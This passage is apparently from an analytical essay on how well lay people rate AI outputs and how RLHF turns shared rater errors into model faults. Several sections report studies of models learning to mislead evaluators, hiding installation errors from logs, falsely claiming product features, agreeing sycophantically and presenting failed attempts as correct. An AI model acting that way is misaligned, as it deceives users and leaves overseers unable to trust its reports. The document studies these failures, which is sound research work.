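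The bus also shows that the two properties in the definition of "fuzzy" don't always occur together. The criteria for a bus are hard to write down, yet people seldom disagree about buses. *benchmarking real work*, a post from May 2026, instead separates fuzzy tasks into those with an unclear goal, such as "Write something moving", and those where it is hard to check whether anyone has reached the goal. "Teach this student fractions so that she still knows them in June" has a clear goal, but nobody can check on the day of the lesson whether the tutor has achieved it.

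Leike had described such tasks in an earlier talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as ones that have a true answer we usually don't learn. His examples included which of two responses is better, whether a statement is true, and whether a person came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. These questions pose different problems for a lay evaluator. The first may be partly a matter of taste, the second may need a specialist, and the third may depend on events missing from the record of the agent's actions.

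Bowkis and colleagues focus mainly on researchers who supervise AI research, so a task they call hard is usually hard for experts. They separately mention tasks that experts can supervise but non-experts cannot, and recommend these for experiments because the expert's verdict can serve as the reference judgement. Much of what lay evaluators rate probably falls into this second category.

The word "systematically" in their definition also matters, because a majority vote can make up for weak individual judgement but not for a cue that misleads most evaluators. Suppose each evaluator has a 55% chance of choosing the better of two answers, and their errors are independent. A majority of 101 evaluators will be right about 84% of the time. If a misleading cue lowers each evaluator's chance to 45%, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time.

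### Schemes that already score tasks

Researchers have begun to score tasks on features much like Shanteau's, although they aim to predict what AI can learn. Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse.

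The largest such exercise, *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026), starts with 17,951 tasks from a US government database of occupations. A language model first set aside the tasks that need a physical body, 44% of those it scored. It then scored each remaining task from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, and the researchers converted the average to a 0 to 100 scale. One dimension is how far success can be verified, from contested professional judgement to a fully automatic check. Another combines how often performance signals arrive with how well those signals split into parts. A third is whether the work leaves an output that someone can inspect.

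Inspectable output had an average score of 6.6 and verification only 5.2, so work often produces something to look at but no dependable way to tell whether it is right. The dimensions also tended to rise and fall together, with a single factor accounting for 69% of the variation. As with Shanteau's professions, this makes it hard to separate the effects of individual features.

These scores predict lay ratings poorly, because an automatic check doesn't help a person who doesn't have it. Tax preparers score 71, among the ten highest occupations, because their work follows rules and happens on a computer, but few people could find the error in a stranger's tax return. Averaging the dimensions is also a problem, because a high score on one makes up for a low score on another, whereas one missing condition can ruin a lay evaluator's rating. If a contract summary omits the penalty clause, it doesn't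 help that the summary is short and easy to split into sentences.

Any single scale of difficulty will hide some of these differences. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a 2026 post, compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One reader replied that tasks that merely take a lot of resources to verify should be kept separate from the rest. This distinction is also useful for lay ratings, since more time would help raters complete such a check but not judge an outcome that is a year away.

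### Predictions for nine tasks

The scores below are for an adult evaluator with no special training, a few minutes and no tools. The evaluator sees the user's message and the model's output. For the translation, they also see the original text and can read both languages, but they have never worked as a translator. For the program, they see the code but do not run it.

"Predictable" means the information available at the time has a stable relationship to the right verdict. "Outcome feedback" means ordinary people have regularly found out in daily life whether such judgements were right. "Splits into parts" means the judgement divides into smaller, easier ones. "Objective check" means some test could settle the matter at the time of rating, even if the evaluator lacks it. "Fault visible" is defined earlier.

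| Task | Predictable | Outcome feedback | Splits into parts | Objective check | Fault visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in ordinary photos | High | High | High | Medium | High |
| Tone of a short text | High | High | Medium | Low | High |
| Advice on common symptoms | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Professional translation | High | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Program correctness | High | Low | Medium | High | Medium |
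| Validity of a data analysis | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Whether a comforting reply endorses the user's view of events | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | High |
| Whether advice or tutoring helps later | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Promise of a research proposal | Low | Low | Medium | Low | Low |

All 45 scores are inferences from the theory, and a reasonable person could change many of them by one step. Each row also covers a wide range of tasks. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink told their model to score "draft written correspondence" differently for a legal secretary and a chief executive, and a ten-line program likewise differs from a ten-thousand-line one.

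The next table lists what these features predict. "High" accuracy means ratings usually match the reference judgement, and "low" means they do little better than guessing. The predicted direction of error also depends on whether familiar cues still work.

| Task | Predicted accuracy | Predicted direction of error |
|---|---|---|
| Objects in ordinary photos | High | Scattered slips, mostly random |
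| Tone of a short text | High | Differences between groups of readers |
| Advice on common symptoms | Medium | Accepting confident advice that omits a warning |
| Professional translation | Medium | Overrating fluent sentences that change the meaning |
| Program correctness | Low | Accepting tidy code that fails on some inputs |
| Validity of a data analysis | Low | Accepting a clear result from an unsuitable method |
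| Whether a comforting reply endorses the user's view of events | Medium, or low if the user is the evaluator | Failing to notice the endorsement |
| Whether advice or tutoring helps later | Low | Preferring what is pleasant and easy now |
| Promise of a research proposal | Low | Preferring fluent, detailed and ambitious proposals |

Lay evaluators should judge photos and tone well because they have judged both all their lives and what they are judging is in front of them. An objective check matters less for tone, since tone is mostly a matter of how readers react. The main risk is that the evaluators and the eventual readers belong to groups with different manners.

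Advice on common symptoms falls in the middle. Many people know that a sore throat usually passes, and they would probably reject advice to treat it with bleach. They are less likely to notice that the model failed to ask something important, such as how long a fever has lasted, because nothing in the response shows that a question is missing.

The split is clearer in translation, where bilingual evaluators should judge style better than exact meaning. They can check the text sentence by sentence and have had plenty of practice at hearing whether a sentence sounds natural. But in daily life they seldom find out that a contract's "may" should have been "must".

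Good checks help lay evaluators least with programs and data analyses. Tests can settle much of what matters about a program, but they don't help someone who only reads the code. Wei observes that verifying another person's data-processing code can take as long as writing it. This comparison applies to people who can write such code. With a data analysis, evaluators must also judge whether the method suits the data, which may remain unclear even when every calculation is right.

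Evaluating the comforting reply takes no technical knowledge. Suppose a user writes that her sister ruined the wedding out of jealousy. "That sounds painful" acknowledges her feelings, while "your sister was clearly jealous" endorses her account of someone the model has never heard from. The difference is visible in the text, but both sentences are kind, so an evaluator who asks whether the reply is kind will miss it. A user who already believes the account will probably see the endorsement as accurate.

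When raters judge later benefit or research promise, the outcomes that would show whether they are right mostly haven't happened yet. Wei gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which takes a moment to propose and years to evaluate. Similarly, a student may learn less from a tutor's clear explanation than from a harder exercise, but can report only how the lesson felt. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a common argument that even peer reviewers often can't tell how much a research idea will matter. The history of the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, gives this some support. Bowkis and colleagues point out that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the aether until experiment and Einstein's theory led them to give it up. Experts should therefore have less of an advantage over lay raters on these two tasks than on translation or code.

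A simpler theory, that lay people judge badly whenever a subject is technical, would predict much of the same ordering. But it would also predict that they can judge the comforting reply and the later benefit of tutoring, since these need little or no specialist knowledge. If lay evaluators do judge these as well as they judge tone, then outcome feedback and visibility add little to the simpler theory. The prediction that evaluators are too lenient could be wrong even if their accuracy is low. If they rejected sound programs as often as they accepted faulty ones, misplaced trust in polished output would not explain their low accuracy.

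## How do rating errors become faults in a trained model?

If lay evaluators are too lenient towards polished work, the effect on a trained model depends on whether their mistakes are random or shared. Shared mistakes change what the model learns, while random ones mainly make training more expensive, because the developer needs more ratings to average them out.

The effect of majority voting described earlier already appears with five people. If each independently has a 70% chance of judging an answer correctly, the chance that at least three of them do is

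10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84

The terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five people are correct. If a hidden fault lowers each person's chance of being correct to 40%, the sum falls to 0.32.

Reward models usually learn from individual choices, but random error affects them in a similar way. Suppose 80% of attentive evaluators prefer answer A to answer B, but half of all ratings come from people choosing at random. A's share then falls to 65%. A still leads, but its margin over 50% has halved, from 30 points to 15, so the developer needs at least four times as many ratings to be equally sure that the lead is real.

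Random error does more harm when ratings are scarce, because the reward model then overrates some outputs by chance and training for high scores steers the model towards them. Errors that look random may also be shared across raters. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions can shift raters' states systematically, and that the learned reward may then reflect the shift. For example, if tired raters all begin to favour the shorter answer, the model learns to be brief for a reason unrelated to quality.

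### From a slight preference to a common fault

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward-model formula given earlier, people prefer A to B with probability P when the difference between the two scores is r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)). Suppose a polished wrong answer beats a plain right one in 60% of comparisons. The reward model then learns to score the wrong answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. More ratings from the same kind of people would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error.

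*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief. It assumes unlimited ratings, which removes random error, and shows how raters' shared preference for agreement can still give agreeing answers a higher reward.

Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, while a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. In the idealised version that Shapira and colleagues study, training multiplies each answer's probability by e^(βr), where r is the answer's score, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A larger β means that training favours high scores more strongly. With a score gap of 0.41, each unit of β multiplies the odds of the wrong answer by 1.5.

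Suppose a model starts out giving the polished wrong answer 20% of the time and the plain right one 80% of the time. The table shows how often it gives the wrong answer after training.

| Strength of training (β) | 60% of raters prefer the wrong answer | 60% of raters prefer the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 27% | 14% |
| 5 | 65% | 3% |
| 10 | 94% | 0.4% |

A mild preference among raters, whether good or bad, can therefore become near-uniform behaviour in the model. But if a model almost never produces a certain fault to begin with, training has little to amplify, at least until optimisation is very strong.

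A wrong answer can win most of its comparisons with right answers and still earn a lower reward than their average. Suppose it beats each of nine right answers 60% of the time but loses 99% of the time to a tenth, which is unusually clear. The wrong answer wins 54% of all comparisons, but the right answers have the higher average score because the clear one scores 4.6 above the wrong answer and the other nine score only 0.41 below it. Because a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones, a good answer that raters easily recognise does a lot to protect a model from their weaknesses.

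### Which errors survive selection

Ratings also work as a filter. Suppose a model produces 100 outputs, of which 80 are correct, 10 have obvious errors and 10 have errors that evaluators find hard to spot. Evaluators approve 95% of the correct outputs and catch 90% of the obvious errors, but only 40% of the hard-to-spot ones.

| | Produced | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80 | 76 |
| Obvious error | 10 | 1 |
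| Hidden error | 10 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 83 |

About 8% of the approved outputs (7 of 83) are wrong, compared with 20% before, but six of those seven errors are hidden. If the developer trains the model to produce outputs in the approved proportions, the model makes fewer errors, but the remaining ones are harder to find.

The evaluators now look worse at their job, although they haven't changed. They used to approve 7 of 20 wrong outputs, or 35%, but with the new mix of errors they would approve about 53%. The false approval rate can therefore rise even when the model has improved, so a developer needs a separate measure of correctness to interpret the rise.

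Hidden errors also fell in this example, from 10% of outputs to 7%, because the evaluators still approved right outputs more often than wrong ones. If they had approved only half of the right outputs, perhaps because plain answers seemed thin, hidden errors would have risen to 13% of the outputs they approved.

### An experiment with timed evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested with real people whether this kind of training makes wrong answers more convincing, using two tasks that had reference judgements.

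The reading task used questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, a language model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. In the programming task, another model wrote a Python program, which counted as right if it passed every test supplied with the problem, an average of 34 tests.

The researchers trained the reading model using two different reward models, one trained on people's judgements of arguments in this kind of task and the other on visitors' votes on Chatbot Arena (now Arena). They had too few human ratings to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. The test-based reward had a correlation of 0.59 with human verdicts, compared with 0.63 between different people's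 verdicts and only 0.49 between true correctness and human verdicts.

For the main study, the researchers hired 35 readers through Upwork, a website for freelancers. All were native English speakers with experience of reading and question-answering, and most described themselves as teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They knew Python, so they were not fully lay evaluators. They had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and neither knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF.

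Approval rose in all three versions of the experiment, while correctness barely changed.

| | Rise in approval | False approval rate before RLHF | False approval rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, reward from Arena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues calculated these false approval rates only on questions the model got wrong both before and after training. With the task-specific reward, the readers' overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than guessing between two answers.

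Evaluators were as careful after RLHF as before. Readers used the full three minutes in both conditions, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF, 558 seconds against 540. But before RLHF, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After RLHF, the arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable.

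The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. Some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests evaluators wrote. In one case, the program written before RLHF passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and the one written after passed only 26.8%, but the error in the earlier program was easier to find. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often.

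### What a later check found

The experiment used small models that are now well out of date, and later work has found serious problems with its training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task scored arguments about a story without being given the story.

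The language model was given only the opening of each story. Using GPT‑4o, Chandna and colleagues estimated that 86–88% of these openings lacked the information needed to choose the right answer. When they repeated the original training, the model gave the same letter almost every time. It could rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't identify one, so the main way left to earn a higher reward was to argue more convincingly.

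They then reran the version with the general reward model, giving both models the full story. They also switched to a newer language model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. The missing text therefore doesn't fully explain the original result.

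The version of the critique on LessWrong, a discussion site, includes a reply from Wen's team. The team said that many companies train on shortened texts because they lack the computing power for long ones. The team also said it had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

The critics have the better case on the main point, since this setup can't show how often ordinary RLHF produces misleading models. But they did not repeat the human study, so they have not overturned the finding that real readers accepted more wrong answers from these models. They also left the programming experiment largely untested. They found that about 35% of its problem descriptions were cut off during training, but said they would be somewhat surprised if such flaws explained most of the effect.

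The experiment therefore supports the narrower claim that training makes wrong answers more convincing when the reward can't distinguish them from right ones. Lay evaluators often can't tell the two apart, because few people would, for example, read a forty-page contract to rate a summary of it.

### When raters see only part of what happened

The missing story is an extreme case of a problem that *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses mathematically. Earlier theory assumed that raters see everything a system does. If they do, and if they choose as the Bradley–Terry formula describes, unlimited comparisons are enough to work out the best behaviour.

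Lang and colleagues suppose that the rater sees only some evidence, such as a log, and judges what they believe happened based on it. Ordinary RLHF learns from these judgements, so it favours the system whose work looks best to the rater.

In the paper's main example, an AI assistant has to install two pieces of software. If the second installation fails, an error appears in the log, but the assistant can use a command that hides such errors. A rater who sees no message about the second program can't tell whether the assistant skipped it or hid a failure.

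Suppose, for illustration, that the rater assigns a value of 0 to a skipped installation, −2 to a failure with an error message and −5 to a hidden failure. If a silent log makes the rater suspect a hidden failure with probability p, the log has an expected value of −5p. When p is below 40%, this is better than −2, so training teaches the assistant to hide errors. The rater's values are sensible, since a hidden failure is the worst outcome. The fault arises because the rater underestimates the chance that a silent log hides a failure.

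Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, in which the system leads raters to overestimate its work more and gets a higher apparent value. The opposite problem, which they call overjustification, is that the system wastes effort on making good work visible. In their example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant prints a long log that the rater would prefer not to see. If the rater is too quick to suspect failure when there is no message, training favours printing the log.

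Their main theorem concerns cases where the truly best behaviour and the behaviour that RLHF favours are different. It assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence. The favoured behaviour must then show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reason is short. For any behaviour,

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The behaviour that RLHF favours has a higher apparent value than the best behaviour but a lower true value. Raters must therefore overestimate its value more than they overestimate the best behaviour's, or underestimate it less. The first case is deceptive inflation. The second is overjustification, in which the system gives up true value to make its work look as good as it is.

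If lay evaluators are usually too trusting, deceptive inflation should be the more common of the two. The theorem doesn't give a frequency for either, because that depends on what raters see and what they assume about the parts they don't see.

A developer who knows what raters can see may be able to correct for what they miss. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed, and the corrected method found the best behaviour in three. But some information is missing from the ratings. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant used the hiding command, so no number of comparisons can show how much raters would mind the command.

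Noisy evidence is less of a problem than missing information. Lang and colleagues show that unlimited choices can still determine the true values if the evidence is only noisy and the rater reasons correctly about what it implies. Noise in what raters see acts like random error in how they judge it, while missing information acts like systematic error.

### A shopping assistant trained on simulated ratings

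Chatbots built for *RLHS* and later tested for *Machine Bullshit* showed something close to deceptive inflation. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated shop where customers can't see a product's features and have to ask an assistant. Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, but none of the three on offer has it. An assistant that admits this may disappoint the customer, while one that falsely claims a television has 8K will please them until the television arrives.

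A large language model, Llama‑3.1‑70B, simulated the customers whose ratings trained these chatbots. It chose the better of two conversations before it was shown whether the purchase was suitable. The researchers used 10,000 such choices to train each chatbot.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) then measured how the training had changed the assistants' claims. The title uses "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech that is indifferent to truth. The table shows how often one assistant, based on Llama‑3‑8B, told customers that a product had the feature they wanted.

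| Assistant's information about the feature | Said yes before RLHF | Said yes after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not known | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The assistant became slightly more accurate about products that had the feature and much less accurate about the others. A rater who can't check whether a product has the feature rewards all three kinds of yes, so training made the assistant say yes more often in every row.

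The training seems to have changed what the assistant claimed more than what it represented as true. The researchers compared the probability the model assigned to a statement with whether the model made that statement to the customer. Their "Bullshit Index" is 1 minus the absolute value of the correlation between the two, so it is near 0 when claims closely follow the model's probabilities (or consistently contradict them) and 1 when they are unrelated. The index rose by 0.285 after RLHF.

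The assistants also did more paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. In the shop, paltering rose by 57.8% and unverified claims by 55.6%. Paltering lowered the quality of customers' decisions by 0.89 after training, compared with 0.49 before, on a scale where a suitable product at the lowest price scores 1, buying nothing scores 0 and an unsuitable product scores −1.

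Another language model, o3‑mini, identified the paltering and other misleading language. The researchers checked its labels in two studies with 1,200 and 300 people, and the labels matched the majority's judgement 70–90% of the time. But participants often disagreed with one another, so the counts of misleading language are less certain than the counts of false claims about features.

*RLHS* reports a separate experiment in which 200 human participants used the trained assistants. Those who shopped with an RLHF-trained assistant rated it 3.74 out of 5 on average right after deciding. Their purchases had an average value of −0.16, which is worse than buying nothing. The paper's proposed remedy is to change the rating task by asking for ratings after a simulated outcome.

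These experiments show that a reward for immediate satisfaction can produce false claims, but they don't establish how large the effect would be with human raters. A person might have been more suspicious than the simulated customer, but couldn't have seen the product's features either. The effect was also much smaller outside the shop. Across 2,400 scenarios with 100 other kinds of assistant, the four measured forms of misleading language rose by 7.9% to 9.9%.

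### When does training on ratings improve a model?

Defenders of RLHF can reply that this is a side effect of a method that mostly works. The filter in the earlier example removed more than half of the model's errors. In the corrected reading experiment by Chandna and colleagues, a reward model trained on people's general preferences raised accuracy by 23 percentage points. They accept that training on ratings creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has already happened in products trained on users' ratings. But they doubt that the harm usually outweighs the gains when raters and models have enough information.

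Both effects can occur in the same model. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions with known answers and added a user's wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they produced 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

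A model then wrote several answers to each question, and the one with the highest score from the reward model was kept. Choosing from more answers made agreement more common on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and correction more common on the rest. The same reward model therefore improved answers to most of these questions but worsened them for a large minority, which an average score across all the questions could hide.

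Whether the gains dominate depends first on whether raters prefer right answers to the wrong ones the model actually produces. Raters who reliably reject nonsense may still prefer a fluent mistake to a plain correct answer, and they will face this choice more often as training removes the nonsense. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical overview, lists the preference for fluent wrong answers among common errors in rating data and suggests expert ratings and fact-checking to reduce them. It also warns that a trained model may produce answers unlike those the reward model learned from. A reward model that was accurate at the start of training may therefore be less accurate by the end.

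The model must also be able to produce right answers. In the reading experiment, learning to answer correctly helped far more than learning to argue well, but only when the model could read the whole story. Similarly, a model that can't solve a very hard problem may still learn from ratings to write a better-looking attempt.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* cites work by Gao and colleagues, who found that too much training on an imperfect learned reward can reduce a model's true performance. At first, the easiest ways to raise the score may be real improvements, but later more of the available gains come from the reward model's mistakes. A developer who watches only the score will not see this change, because the score keeps rising.

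Faults can also become more common when raters make no mistakes. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), a model's better answers also tended to contain a particular bias. The annotators had no preference for the bias, but by choosing the better answers they also selected biased ones. The bias appeared in 19% of outputs before training and in all of them afterwards. Just picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. More careful raters might not have prevented this, because the developer wanted them to choose the better answers.

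Developers can avoid rating errors on some tasks by rewarding only results that a program can check, but this leaves other behaviour unsupervised. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on arithmetic puzzles 20 times, rewarding it only for solving them. The share of puzzles it solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures it acknowledged varied from 26% to 90%, because the reward did not depend on acknowledging them. In some runs, the model falsely presented more than a quarter of its failed attempts as correct. A developer who replaces raters with an automatic check still needs a way to judge how the model reports its failures.

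## Which tasks do lay evaluators judge well?

If the account of task features is right, lay people should do best at recognising ordinary things. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled the photos in ImageNet, a collection of millions of images used to train and test image-recognition systems. They saw a definition, such as one for a type of vehicle, and picked out the matching photos. In 2009, the project's researchers had a separate group check a sample, and an average of 99.7% of the labels were right. The photos don't change, the object is in plain view, and people have had a lifetime of practice at naming things and being corrected.

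That check compared lay people with other lay people, so it would have missed errors that both groups made. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 6% of the labels in ImageNet's validation set, a part reserved for testing, were wrong. Some photos contain several objects, and some categories are very similar, such as two breeds of terrier. Nearly everyone learns to recognise a dog in daily life, but few people learn to tell such breeds apart.

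Volunteers can classify galaxies well, even though daily life gives them no practice at it. Galaxy Zoo, which began in 2007, asked the public to classify telescope images of nearly a million galaxies as spirals or smooth ellipses. About 100,000 people made more than 40 million classifications, and the results were consistent with professional astronomers' classifications of a subset of the galaxies. The shape is visible in the image and there are only a few categories, so a short tutorial could teach the cues. This fits the finding from lens model research that instruction about the cues can partly replace outcome feedback.

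Galaxy Zoo also shows that averaging does not remove an error that evaluators share. Volunteers reported more anticlockwise than clockwise spirals, so the astronomers showed them mirror images of the galaxies. A real excess would have reversed, but the volunteers still reported too many anticlockwise spirals, which meant the excess came from their own bias. Combining roughly 40 classifications per galaxy could not correct for it.

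Crowd workers also did well at labelling short texts. In 2008, Snow and colleagues tested them on five tasks, one of which was to score how strongly news headlines expressed emotions such as anger or joy. The researchers paid just $2 for 7,000 labels, and the combined labels of four workers were enough to match the quality of an expert's, as *Statistical Parsing by Machine Learning from a Classical Arabic Treebank* (2015) recounts. A headline's wording conveys its emotional tone, and ordinary readers have a lifetime of practice at recognising it. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) credit Snow's study with driving the widespread use of crowd workers to build training data and tests for language systems.

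### Lay panels as fact-checkers

Judging whether news is true should be harder, because most of the evidence is outside the article. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, using 207 articles that Facebook's software had selected for being widely shared, likely to be false, or about civic or health topics. They recruited 1,128 Americans through Mechanical Turk. Each person saw only the headline and opening of 20 articles, and half also saw the publisher's web domain. Participants answered seven questions about each article's accuracy, and the researchers averaged the answers into one score. Three professional fact-checkers independently researched every article to provide the reference judgement.

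The fact-checkers' scores correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. When lay raters could see the publisher, the average score from a group of eight, balanced between Democrats and Republicans, correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.58. With 22 raters, the correlation was 0.66.

The lay panel did not really outperform the professionals, because it had an easier target. The average of three fact-checkers contains less random error than one fact-checker's score. If a fourth fact-checker agreed with the other three as well as they agreed with each other, that person's correlation with their average would be

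0.62 / √((1 + 2 × 0.62) / 3) ≈ 0.72

The panel of 22 was therefore probably a little worse than one additional professional. That is still impressive, given that the panelists had read only a headline and an opening and that ten ratings cost about 90 cents.

Allen and colleagues also measured how often the panel scored an article that most fact-checkers had called true above one that most had not. A panel of 26 did so 86% of the time. Unlike accuracy, this figure doesn't depend on how many of the articles are true. It was at least 90% for articles on which all three fact-checkers agreed and between 74% and 78% for the rest, which professionals also found difficult or which may have no single right answer.

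Most of the cues that helped these raters were in the headline and opening, since showing the publisher raised the correlation by only 0.03 to 0.06. Many false headlines are implausible or sensational, and readers have seen plenty of them. A false sentence in a chatbot's answer often lacks such cues, since it may be as calm and plausible as the true sentences around it. The good results for news may therefore not carry over to factual errors in AI output.

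### Why a balanced panel can beat its members

Allen and colleagues stress that individual participants often misjudged headlines even when the panel did well. A rough calculation from the results for panels of 8 and 22 suggests that a single rater's scores would correlate at only about 0.3 with the fact-checkers' average.

To see where the improvement comes from, we can split a rating into four parts:

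rating = deserved score + shared error + partisan error + individual error

Suppose an article deserves a 3 out of 7, but Democrats tend to rate it 2 and Republicans 4. In a panel with equal numbers of each, the partisan errors cancel and the average is 3. Individual errors are random, so they also tend to cancel, but any error that all the raters share remains in the average.

Averaging probably mattered more than political balance in this study. Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a panel made up only of Democrats was not significantly better or worse than a balanced one. Selecting people who knew more about politics or scored higher on a test of reflective thinking did not significantly improve a panel of 26, but it roughly halved the number of people needed to match the agreement between fact-checkers. Political balance is still valuable when nobody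 knows in advance which side will be wrong, and it makes the result easier for both sides to trust.

Balance can't help when both sides make the same mistake. It also works less well where one group greatly outnumbers another, because a simple average lets the majority decide what is true about the minority. The subject matters too, since readers can notice a one-sided story more easily than a misused statistic. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites research in which crowd ratings of credibility tracked journalism experts' judgements more closely than science experts' judgements.

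### Community Notes

The largest working example of lay fact-checking is Community Notes, on the social network X. Users write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or not. X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains how X's main algorithm does this. It predicts each rating as

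baseline + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm estimates all these numbers from the ratings alone. If only one political side likes a note, the last term accounts for most of its support, and the helpfulness score stays low. X publishes a note if this score reaches 0.40 and the note meets several other conditions.

The algorithm also pulls every note's score towards zero, as if about nine extra people had rated its helpfulness as zero. A note with k real ratings therefore needs an average of about 0.40 × (1 + 9/k), after adjusting for the raters' generosity and viewpoints. The average must be 0.76 with ten ratings and 0.44 with a hundred. This protects against a few early enthusiasts, but it delays good notes that attract little attention.

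Crowdsourced fact-checking seems to be accurate, at least on some subjects. Laprevotte cites a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) cites research in which crowd checks and professional fact-checks in Taiwan largely agreed, but it adds that notes often rely on the work of professional fact-checkers. Raters of those notes have a written explanation and a link to consult, which makes their task easier than judging a claim without them.

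The system's main weakness is how much it misses. X publishes only about 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the post appeared, when most of the post's eventual viewers have already seen it. Meta's similar system publishes 6%. Many of the unpublished notes are probably bad, but not all. Laprevotte rebuilt X's main algorithm and examined unpublished notes that met every condition except the required helpfulness score. About a third had good enough ratings and only needed more of them. *Beyond the Crowd* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem in a set of 30,791 health notes, 87.9% of which never got enough ratings for a verdict.

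The missing ratings are spread unevenly. Wack, Warren and Alam (2026), in *The Laziness of the Crowd*, studied 2,250 posts about vaccines that had at least one proposed note. They asked 382 people how believable each claim was and how hard it would be to check. X displayed a note on 9.3% of the claims people thought easiest to check and 5.0% of those they thought hardest. For claims that were both hard to check and believable, the figure was 4.6%.

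Users wrote just as many notes for hard claims as for easier ones, but the notes on hard claims received fewer ratings. The number of "not helpful" ratings did not rise, so raters seem to have skipped these notes rather than disagreed with them. Effort may not fully explain this, because notes on harder claims also cited fewer sources and raters more often called them incomplete. The measure of difficulty is also weak, because only two people judged each post and they agreed little. However, random error of this kind would usually make the pattern look smaller than it is.

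Raters may also approve notes for the wrong reasons. Wu and colleagues used language models to check whether health notes were relevant, correct and helpful. Only 73% of the notes that the crowd had rated helpful passed all three checks. Wu and colleagues conclude that voters often confuse fluent writing with accuracy, a mistake we should expect from people who use polish as a cue. This doesn't contradict the 98% figure, since the checks covered more than accuracy and a wider range of health topics. The language models' standards may also differ from a doctor's.

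Requiring agreement across political sides also favours topics on which people can agree and, as *Community Notes* (2025) points out, may neglect contentious claims that are verifiably true or false. When the two sides disagree, a balanced average of their judgments can still give the right answer if their errors cancel, but X's system will probably publish nothing.

### Ability and effort

People can give poor ratings on tasks they could have done well. Raters on X can skip a hard note, but paid crowd workers who skip a hard comparison may lose the payment, so they may be tempted to click without checking. Participants in Allen and colleagues' study had to rate whatever they were shown, and the researchers warn that a very inattentive crowd would do worse.

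A worker's record on a platform doesn't reliably show whether they work carefully. *Brexit Means Brexit* (2026) describes a project in which Mechanical Turk workers labelled Reddit texts as for Brexit, against it or neither. Several of the most active workers hadn't read the texts, even though their approval rates were at least 98%. The paper explains that employers hesitate to reject bad work because workers may retaliate with bad reviews. The researchers identified these workers by measuring how often each worker agreed with the majority, then removed their labels and had the texts labelled again.

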